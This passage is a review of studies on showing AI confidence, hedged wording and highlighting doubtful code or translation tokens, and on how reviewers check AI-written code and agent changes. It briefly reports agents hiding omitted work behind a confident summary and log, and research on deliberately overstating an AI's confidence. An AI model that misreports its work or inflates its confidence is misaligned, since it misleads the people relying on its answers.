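The inflated display still puts 18 of the 20 errors in the lower half. If Anna worked through her suggestions from lowest to highest confidence, this display would work as well for her as the calibrated one. But if she judged each suggestion as it came up, she would probably see 90% and move on without checking.

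Some real models come close to the flat display. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when small language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters are simply asked for a percentage, they state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

### Following the number without deciding better

An early experiment tested confidence displays under favourable conditions, because the confidence figures it showed were well calibrated. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 40 more, first alone and then with help from an AI. For half of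 them, the help included a message that the AI was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%.

Participants who weren't shown the AI's confidence switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who were shown it switched more often when it was above 80% and seemed to switch slightly less when it was below 60%. The pattern held even when participants had to decide whether to hand the case over to the AI without seeing its prediction, so they had understood the confidence figure and used it.

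Yet their final answers were no more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75% of the time, and the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. When the AI's confidence was low, their own judgment was no better than its prediction, so relying on their judgment instead did not help. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them that the AI did not know the person's marital status. But this AI was only one percentage point less accurate than the version that did, so the advantage was small.

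Only 36 people saw the confidence figures, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The explanation is still convincing because participants and the AI worked from the same few facts. A doctor, by contrast, can examine the patient, and a programmer can run the code.

Confidence figures may have less effect on people's overall opinion of an AI. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the confidence shown with each prediction had minimal effect on trust, compared with the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed. This could be consistent with the income experiment, since people can use the figure to judge each prediction without changing their overall opinion of the AI.

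### Percentages, hedges and warnings

Percentages are the most exact way to show confidence, and they let users compare answers. But people don't agree on what a given percentage means. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues) notes that 75% counted as high confidence in one study and as medium in another. The paper used the labels "high", "medium" and "low" instead, which are easier to read but hide differences within each label. A cutoff can also exaggerate small differences, as the red triangle at 60% seems to have done for the veterinary radiologists.

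Language models can express doubt in the answer itself, and readers respond strongly to the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, though a designer might use the two interchangeably. All the published figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 ratings per phrase, so part of the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance.

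*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in AI answers on 404 online workers, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023. The researchers chose questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong. The first group saw the answers without hedges. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in the third, half began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the internet.

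| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. The wording may matter because it changes what people think is causing the uncertainty. Participants who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (21% against 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

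The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92% to 89% when the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, so the gain outweighed the loss. If the same effects held for a more accurate AI, random hedges would lower overall accuracy once fewer than about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should do better, but this experiment did not test them.

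It also helped that people could check other sources, which participants in the income experiment could not do. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching the internet when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't.

A display can also show a warning only when the AI is unsure, as one version of the explained AI did in the meal experiment. This spares people from reading a figure on every answer, and they may be less likely to start ignoring the warnings. But users might assume that an answer without a warning is correct. Kim and colleagues found little sign of this. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants were right 44% of the time in the first-person group and 33% in the impersonal group, compared with 33% for people who never saw any hedges. However, half of all answers carried a hedge, which could have kept people on guard throughout. Users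 might be less careful with a tool that warns them only once in 50 answers.

Designers can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer, such as tokens in code. Bo and colleagues tested marking doubtful passages in advice on logic questions. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges, including one with a number ("I am 60% confident that…"). It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

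### What models know and what readers infer

Without a confidence display, people have to guess how sure a language model is from the way it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way. They took each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They showed people the model's answer and explanation, without a confidence figure, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across all experiments, 301 people judged 40 questions each. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o on trivia.

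The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations were not much better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60, and they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This is the best argument for a display, because it suggests that the model has useful information that its prose doesn't convey. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training on human preferences may reward detailed, persuasive explanations, or a model that has already produced an answer may then generate whatever text fits it best, which will tend to sound assertive.

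The researchers then had the models write explanations worded with low, medium or high confidence, and readers' estimates followed the wording closely. To simulate a display in which the wording matches the model's internal confidence, they kept only the responses where it did. With these responses, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

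But matching the wording did not improve people's answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants lacked specialist knowledge and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in the income experiment, they had learned when to doubt the AI but had no better answer of their own. A display could still help such people if they can leave the question open or ask an expert, options these experiments did not offer.

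### A bare probability against a fluent explanation

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that participants corrected more AI errors when they saw probabilities than when they saw a written explanation. Science and engineering students were given ten visual puzzles and had to pick the missing panel from eight options. The AI was wrong on four of the ten. Participants who saw its answer with a fluent written explanation rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 16.2% of those cases. Participants who saw its answer with a probability for each option did so in 37.5%.

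Each group had only 20 people, so the comparison is between 13 recoveries in 80 attempts and 30 in 80. The statistical test across all four groups with AI help gave p = .055, just above the usual significance threshold of .05. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those groups either. According to SmarterArticles' commentary *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was called "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. The August 2026 revision dropped that framing.

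Besides the sample size, another problem is that the explanations and probabilities came from different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a neural network trained on this type of puzzle, produced the probabilities. The researchers selected puzzles separately for each group so that each AI got six right and four wrong. DCNet's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot.

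A second experiment, with 80 students and logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), reversed the result. ChatGPT-5 supplied both the explanations and the probabilities. With explanations, people recovered from 47.5% of its errors and had an overall accuracy of 72.5%. With probabilities, they recovered from 35.0% and had an overall accuracy of 47.0%. Cohen and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5 often put a very high probability on a wrong answer, whereas DCNet's probabilities were often spread across the options. Probabilities that are high for right and wrong answers alike can't show people which answers to check. The LSAT result may therefore be due as much to poor probabilities as to good explanations, although the two experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

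People in the puzzle experiment seem to have made too little use of the AI's probabilities. The researchers applied a simple rule to the answers of the 20 people who had seen the probabilities. The rule took the AI's answer if its top choice led the runner-up by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the participant's. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the participants themselves, mostly because it followed the AI more often when the AI was right. But it caught only 31.2% of errors, compared with 37.5% for the participants, so a designer who mainly wants to stop errors from propagating might still prefer to leave the decision to people.

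### How well current models state their confidence

Most users of commercial language models can't see the models' internal probabilities, so a display usually has to rely on the confidence a model states when asked. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

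The average hides the fact that the models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. When they had to predict a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence on average, but the true chance of being right was under 10%. A display of these confidence figures would give users the most false reassurance on hard questions, where they most need a warning. Models marketed as reasoning models did much better on the life-expectancy questions, with an average calibration error of about 4 points, compared with 15 for the others.

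ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, did worst with 0.367. A designer therefore can't assume that a newer model states its confidence more accurately, particularly if it is a small, cheap one.

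How the software asks the model for its confidence also matters. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that broad evaluations find that the prompt has large effects and that no method of asking works best everywhere. A product team that changes its prompt may have to retest its confidence figures.

Research on the inner workings of models suggests that developers could make stated confidence more reliable without making the models themselves more accurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models hold well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Steering the stated figure toward the internal estimate reduced calibration error in every model tested. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence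 to a small set of components and suggests that training after the initial stage may make it worse. Companies that only have access to a model's text would have to wait for developers to make these improvements.

### When the display misleads

People who rely on an inaccurate confidence figure can do worse than they would with an accurate one, and they rarely notice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people guess which of three cities a photograph showed, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average stated confidence varied by group and was 60%, 70% or 80%.

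| AI's average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy over working alone | Noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Shifting the AI's displayed confidence by 10 points in either direction removed roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the AI was overconfident and rejected more correct ones when it was underconfident.

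Fregosi and colleagues studied misleading confidence labels on individual answers. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The confidence label was appropriate on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), misleading on seven (the reverse), and "medium" on five. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was appropriate and by only 2 points when it was misleading.

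Confident errors drew people away from correct answers more often than hesitant errors did, but low confidence on correct answers had a larger effect. On the researchers' index of resistance to correct advice, where values above 1 mean that people rejected the advice more than they accepted it, the score was 0.54 when the AI was confident and 6.29 when it was not. Labels that err toward caution can therefore also do harm, by leading people to reject correct advice.

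Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" for labels that correctly indicated whether the AI was right, which is stricter than the usual meaning. A well-calibrated AI is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and these are confident errors. The 20-point gain is closer to what a display could achieve if the model perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, which no current model does.

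Overstating an AI's confidence may sometimes help. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes research in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This result is plausible where people reject too much good advice, but the method works by misinforming them, and it would also make the AI's errors more persuasive.

Telling people that the AI's confidence figures are off does not solve the problem either. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during practice. About three-quarters of the participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the mismatch, and those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But they also trusted its predictions less, though these were as accurate as before, and rejected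 more of the right ones, so their results did not significantly improve.

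## The case for highlighting doubtful tokens in code

A single confidence figure for a whole program is of little use to a reviewer. If a 60-line program is rated 80%, the programmer still has to search every line for a mistake that may not exist. Highlighting shows confidence for each part of the code, much as a spell-checker underlines doubtful words, so she can go straight to the places that probably need work. This helps because one wrong symbol can break an otherwise sound program, and finding it often takes far longer than fixing it.

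But a highlight saves time only if it marks the right code. The easiest method is to highlight tokens to which the model gave a low probability, but this marks a lot of good code and misses many errors. Researchers have had more success predicting which tokens a programmer will need to change and highlighting those.

### How a probability becomes a highlight

A language model writes code one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the instructions and the code so far. The software then picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the code. A token's generation probability is the probability the model gave it at the step when it was added.

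A designer can turn these probabilities into highlights by setting a threshold and shading every token that falls below it. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models, offered a version of this display.

Here is an invented program that adds up a customer's purchases and gives a discount to anyone who has bought at least 10 items. The threshold is 69%.

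| Point in the invented program | Token written | Generation probability | Correct? | Highlighted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a new variable for the sum | `total` | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Using the same variable again | `total` | 99% | Yes | No |
| Testing for at least 10 items | `>` | 95% | No, it should be `>=` | No |

The interface highlights the variable name because the model gave it a low probability. `amount` or `price_sum` would have worked just as well, so the model spread its probability across several names. Once the program has a name for the sum, only that name makes sense in later references, so its probability jumps.

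The wrong symbol gets no highlight because the model was confident about it, perhaps since similar conditions in its training data usually used `>`. Raising the threshold to 96% would catch this error, but it would also shade every other token with confidence below 96%, and the programmer would have to find the one mistake among them.

Generation probability measures how predictable a token was, which is not quite what a reviewer wants to know. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) proposed an "edit model" that instead predicts how likely a programmer is to change or delete each token. They tested highlights based on each measure with working programmers.

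### Thirty programmers and three flawed programs

The researchers took three easy exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews, and had OpenAI's Codex model write a solution to each. All three solutions contained errors:

- **Ugly Number** checks whether a number's only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. The logic was broadly right, but much of the syntax wasn't Python.
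- **Base 7** converts a number to base 7. Codex's version added an extra 0 to every result.
- **Most Common Word** finds the most frequent word in a paragraph that is not on a list of banned words. It had two small mistakes.

To build the edit model, the researchers asked nine other programmers to correct these solutions, assigning six to each. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. The edit model highlighted any token that at least four of the six had edited, which came to 203 characters across the three programs. To make the comparison fair, they set the generation-probability threshold at 0.694, which highlighted a similar amount, 205 characters.

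The two methods marked very different code. In Base 7, the edit model highlighted only the extra 0, while generation probability highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". In Ugly Number, generation probability missed obvious errors, including a wrong function name, but it highlighted one of the two mistakes in Most Common Word.

The 30 participants all worked for a large American technology company and knew some Python, though 16 had never used an AI code-completion tool. Each corrected all three programs, one without highlights, one with generation-probability highlights and one with edit-model highlights, in random order. They could run a set of unit tests (short automatic checks of the program's output) whenever they liked, and had to stop after 10 minutes.

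| Outcome | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added to the code | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that survived unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Survival of the same tokens among people without highlights | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |

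Participants finished significantly faster with edit-model highlights than with generation-probability highlights. They also finished an average of 40 seconds faster than with no highlights, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = .066). The time limit probably made the benefit look smaller, because it cut off the slowest attempts, which were more common in the other two conditions. Generation-probability highlights had no detectable benefit on any performance measure.

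The differences in unit tests passed were not statistically significant (p = .145), and they are hard to separate from the differences in speed. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who submitted a solution before the limit passed all the tests, so scores depended heavily on who finished in time. On Ugly Number, people who finished in time without highlights passed every test, while those with edit-model highlights passed only 50%. Between 8 and 11 people did the task in each condition, and many ran out of time, so a few individuals could account for this gap. But it's also what we'd expect if some people fixed only the highlighted code.

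The survival figures give the clearest evidence that good highlights change what people do. Without highlights, programmers left 53.5% of the edit model's chosen tokens unchanged. Highlighting those tokens reduced this to 35.3%, a drop of 18 percentage points. Highlighting tokens with low generation probability reduced their survival by only 3 points. Participants evidently either looked at those tokens and saw nothing worth changing, or stopped looking at the highlights altogether. One participant reported having "completely ignored" the highlights because there were so many.

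Good highlights might also make people neglect the rest of the code. Among tokens that the edit model did not highlight, 87.1% survived. The published averages imply that about the same share of those tokens survived when people had no highlights, so participants don't seem to have edited the unmarked code any less. This calculation is rough, and it does not show whether they checked that code as carefully.

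### A nearly ideal predictor

The edit model in this experiment came close to a best case, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. Six people had already corrected each program the participants received, so the model, unlike a commercial tool, did not have to predict anything about new code. The researchers suggest training a general edit model on companies' existing records of how programmers change AI suggestions.

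Those records would give a company far more data than nine programmers' edits, but they would also lack corrections for the errors that programmers routinely overlook. An edit model trained on them would learn that code with such errors needs no change. It could then help programmers fix mistakes they would have found anyway more quickly, without helping them find the ones they miss. The records would also include changes made for taste, such as renaming a variable, and training on these would bring back some of the false alarms that an edit model is supposed to remove.

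In the Base 7 example, deleting the highlighted 0 was enough to pass every unit test, but the program still gave a wrong answer in one unusual case that the tests did not cover. The programmer had to add code to handle that case, and highlights can only mark code that has already been written.

Eight of the 30 participants submitted a program with this gap: three of the nine with edit-model highlights, three of the ten with generation-probability highlights, and two of the eleven with none. These numbers are too small to show that highlights made the mistake more common. But the three with edit-model highlights submitted sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 with generation-probability highlights and 7.53 with none. The edit-model highlights directed them to the visible error, the tests passed, and they had no obvious reason to keep looking.

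Base 7 is also the part of the experiment most relevant to error propagation. Elsewhere, people knew from a failed test that something was wrong and only had to find it. In Base 7, all the tests passed, and the remaining error went into the final program. Several participants said in interviews that they had taken the absence of highlights as a sign that code was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues worry that highlighting may just shift automation bias, so that people trust the highlights too much instead of the code. They suggest marking the margin wherever something may be missing.

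### The same idea in translation

Professional translators often correct machine translations, a job known as post-editing. It resembles reviewing AI-written code, except that translators have no unit tests to run. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights on biomedical abstracts and social media posts translated from English into Italian and Dutch. The study involved 42 professionals, 24 of whom did the main post-editing task, 12 in each language.

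One group of translators saw no highlights. A second saw highlights from a model trained to find translation errors, and a third saw highlights based on the translation system's own uncertainty. A fourth saw "oracle" highlights, which marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed in the same text. The oracle was built almost exactly like the edit model and was also meant as a best case.

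None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. Speed depended more on the individual translator, and the effect of highlights also varied with the text. Two-thirds of the translators given highlights worked more slowly on biomedical texts than they later did without them, and some took twice as long. The same proportion worked faster with highlights on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in medical texts led translators to spend a long time checking terminology, whereas style problems in social media posts are quick to fix.

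Highlights did help with serious errors. The researchers had planted 13 in the texts, for example by removing the "no" from a statement that a study found no significant differences. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without, although most said the highlights hadn't helped them find anything they would otherwise have missed. The highlights based on the system's uncertainty covered all the planted errors. To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran the translation system ten times with parts of it randomly switched off and calculated how much the probabilities varied. This method differs from using raw token probabilities, so the result does not contradict the results for code.

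The study also allows a rough check on whether translators neglected unmarked text. The researchers applied the oracle highlights to the work of translators who had not seen them. The figures below for unmarked text are calculated from the published ratios.

| Share of text edited | Italian, oracle highlights shown | Italian, no highlights | Dutch, oracle highlights shown | Dutch, no highlights |
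|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the oracle marked | 37% | 18% | 26% | 28% |
| All other text | 8% | 3% | 6% | 11% |

Italian translators who saw highlights edited both marked and unmarked text more than those who didn't. Dutch translators who saw highlights edited the marked text about as often as those who didn't, but edited the unmarked text only about half as often. If the unmarked text contained errors, the highlights may have drawn attention away from them. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may explain the contrast. A simpler possible explanation is individual habit, which could easily produce a gap this large with only three translators per language in each condition.

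### Finding faulty lines in new code

A real tool needs a predictor that works on code nobody has corrected yet. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, compared several such predictors. They had GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, write solutions to programming problems and ran hidden tests on the results. When a program failed, they had stronger models look for the smallest repair that passed the tests. If no repair passed, they compared the program with a reference solution where one was available. Any token that the repair changed counted as faulty. These labels come from tests, so unlike an edit model's data, they can include mistakes that programmers tend to overlook.

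Besides generation probability, the researchers tried three signals. They asked the model to state its confidence in each line, and they had it write five more versions of the program to check which parts stayed the same. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates the chance of an error from a language model's internal activity as it processes the code. The table shows how well each signal separated correct lines from faulty ones, measured by AUC (0.5 is no better than chance).

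| Signal | GPT-4o, all problems | Qwen, all problems | GPT-4o, functions from GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence in each line | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among five more versions | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Probe of a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Generation probability did little better than chance, especially for Qwen. Taken as literal probabilities, its values were worse than giving every line the same average. The probes did best overall, but they had trained on problems similar to those in the test. When Gros and Devanbu trained them on the other problem sets and tested them on functions from real GitHub projects, the probes lost most of their advantage. Comparing several versions held up best on that code, but a variable whose name changes between versions will still look doubtful. The model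 also has to write several times as much code, although it can write the versions in parallel.

Some research gives more support to using token probabilities to find errors. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites a study of code completion in which tokens with high uncertainty were significantly more likely to be wrong. The findings may differ because studies define errors differently. Studies of code completion often compare the model's token with the one in the original file, so a different but equally good variable name counts as an error. This will make generation probability look like a better guide to mistakes than it is for a reviewer.

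Even the better-scoring detectors would produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical 200-line file with 4 faulty lines, a detector with an AUC of 0.78, set to catch 3 of the 4, would typically also mark about 65 sound lines. More than half of GPT-4o's programs in this study failed their tests, so faulty lines were fairly common. A stronger model's code would have fewer faulty lines, so a larger share of the highlights would fall on good code unless the detectors improved too.

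Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, found a partial solution to this problem. Probes of a model's internal activity predicted whether a whole program was correct with an AUC of up to 0.90. Locating faulty lines was much harder in a mix of correct and incorrect programs, but when a program was already known to be wrong, the three top-ranked lines included the point of failure 81% of the time in the best setting. Klassert therefore suggests checking the whole program first and highlighting lines only if it looks doubtful. This fits the programming experiment, in which the edit model helped people who already knew from a failed test that their code had a bug.

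### Highlighting choices that matter

Participants in the programming experiment often didn't know what to do with a highlight. One wondered whether to delete the shaded word, add something to it or rewrite the whole line. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built *HiLDe*, a coding assistant that shows alternatives to the highlighted code and explains how they differ.

At each step, the assistant takes the other tokens to which the model assigned a high probability and has the model complete the line from each one. A second language model compares these lines with the original. If an alternative only renames a variable or rewords a message, the second model classes it as minor, and the assistant lowers the uncertainty score for that step. If the alternative makes the program safer or more efficient, the assistant raises the score. The programmer sees only a few highlights and can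 click on one to read short explanations of the options.

This directly addresses the variable-name problem. It also catches some confident errors, because a safer option can trigger a highlight even when the model gave it a low probability. For example, the model tended to store passwords with SHA-256, a common method that is too fast to resist guessing attacks. The assistant could point out slower, more secure methods. It can't help if the right option is missing from the model's list or if the second model misjudges it.

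The researchers tested the assistant with 18 people, mostly graduate students, who used AI coding tools regularly but knew little about security. Each person did two tasks with the new assistant and two with an ordinary one. The ordinary assistant used the same main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and could show up to five complete versions of the code. The researchers chose tasks that were likely to make the model write unsafe code.

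Participants left an average of 2.67 security flaws in their code with the new assistant and 3.89 with the ordinary one, a significant reduction of 31%. They deliberately repaired 42 flaws, 71% of them with the new assistant. With the new assistant, they also spent longer looking at a suggestion before accepting it, 76 seconds on average instead of 36, and took 515 seconds per task instead of 396.

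The edit model seemed to save time, but this assistant added two minutes per task, probably because the two tools dealt with different errors. Most mistakes in the earlier experiment made the program fail its tests, so people would have gone looking for them anyway. A program that stores passwords unsafely still runs, and participants using this assistant passed the tests in 70 of 72 attempts, so they would probably never have looked for the problems that were highlighted. The extra time seems reasonable for finding these errors, which are the most likely to reach the final program.

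The study does not show how much of the improvement came from the highlights, because the assistant also offered ready-made alternatives and explanations from a second model, and the study did not test these features separately. A plain written warning about password storage might have worked just as well. Some flaws also got past everyone who used the new assistant. No one in that group picked the function that would have stopped an attacker from using a symbolic link (a kind of shortcut) to reach files outside a protected folder. One participant with the ordinary assistant did fix the problem after reading the documentation.

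### When an agent writes the whole change

These experiments tested short functions, but coding agents now write changes that run across many files. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Shading individual tokens won't help much with a change of 2,000 lines, because the reviewer still has to scroll through every line.

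A simple alternative is to mark which code came from an AI. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but some was highlighted and labeled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labeled code, but their eye movements suggested that they did not read it more thoroughly. The study didn't measure how many bugs they found. Where agents write nearly all the code, this label would also cover nearly the whole screen.

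*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Code Spotlight, a Meta tool that picks out the few regions of a code change that most need a person's attention. A language model first proposes regions that may have problems with correctness, security or performance. A second pass removes weak candidates, such as false claims. The tool then ranks the remaining regions by severity and shows the top few, each with a reason.

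Keeping the list of highlighted tokens short matters because reviewers tend to check whatever the tool shows them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta in which reviews took 5.5% longer when the software also displayed AI-written fixes. Engineers felt obliged to check the fixes too.

On a benchmark of 298 changes, Code Spotlight was 2.4 times as good as Meta's existing AI reviewer at judging whether a change needed any comment. But the benchmark counts only problems that human reviewers commented on, so Code Spotlight could score well by marking what reviewers already notice, just as an edit model could. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether people catch more errors with the tool's help.

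An earlier experiment suggests that they might not. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review three small programs each, under three different conditions, and collected 72 reviews. The programs contained planted problems. In one condition, developers started from a review written by ChatGPT, which pointed to specific places in the code. They kept 89% of its comments and concentrated on the places it mentioned, whereas they varied widely in where they commented when they worked without help. With ChatGPT's review, they found more of the minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones. ChatGPT has improved since then, and a better review would presumably have pointed to more of the serious problems. But reviewers would still tend to look where the tool pointed, which makes them more likely to miss any problems it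 leaves out.

In one condition, developers received a review that covered every planted problem and were told that an AI had written it. They took as long with this review as they did with no help, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

Agents can also leave out part of what the user asked for, and the result may look complete. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's long log and confident summary often hide the omission. Highlights can't mark the missing part because it has no tokens to highlight, which is also why the edit model couldn't mark the missing case in Base 7.

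Meta's system therefore includes a separate check for what Maddila and colleagues call drift. One model reads the developer's conversation with the agent and infers what the developer wanted. A second model, which doesn't see that conversation, describes what the new code does. A third compares the two accounts and scores the difference from 0 to 100, so a missing feature shows up as a request with no matching code. On 118 changes, the scores agreed closely with those of human judges. When Meta introduced the scores, the mismatch between requests and code fell by a further 5.76 points, though this was not a randomized trial. Maddila and colleagues also report that Meta has not traced any defects to changes that developers reviewed themselves with the system. This is encouraging, but there may be defects that no one has discovered yet.

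## The case for making answers easier to check

Even a perfect highlight only shows a reviewer where to look. She still has to work out whether the code there is right, and if that takes as long as writing it herself, she may decide not to bother. Some researchers think a major reason people accept AI errors is that checking takes more effort than it seems likely to save. On this view, designers should make checking easier, instead of making people think harder as cognitive forcing does.

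Suppose Anna later loses 40 minutes to each error she misses, and checking a suggestion gives her a 50% chance of catching an error if there is one. If 20% of the suggestions are wrong, each check saves her 4 minutes on average (0.2 × 0.5 × 40), so checking is worthwhile if it takes less than 4 minutes. If only 2% are wrong, a check saves her just 24 seconds on average.

So as AI gets more accurate, checks have to be quicker for people to bother with them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output in high-stakes fields, adds that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Anna at least suffers the consequences of her own mistakes. A reviewer with a daily quota loses time on every check, while the person harmed by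 a missed error may be a patient or a customer.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* to explain why so many earlier experiments had found that explanations don't reduce overreliance. They argue that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a list of ingredients is little help to someone judging a photograph of a meal if checking the list takes as much work as judging the photograph without it.

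Researchers tested this idea with mazes, because checking a marked route through a maze is much easier than finding a route yourself. Across five studies, 731 online workers had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. When the AI also showed its route to a wrong exit, the route went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
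|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without the AI's route highlighted | 340 | Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares) but not detectably in smaller ones |
| Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right...") | 340, half of them from the first study | People relied on wrong answers more with written directions |
| How obvious the route's mistake was | 286, most of them from the first two studies | No overreliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
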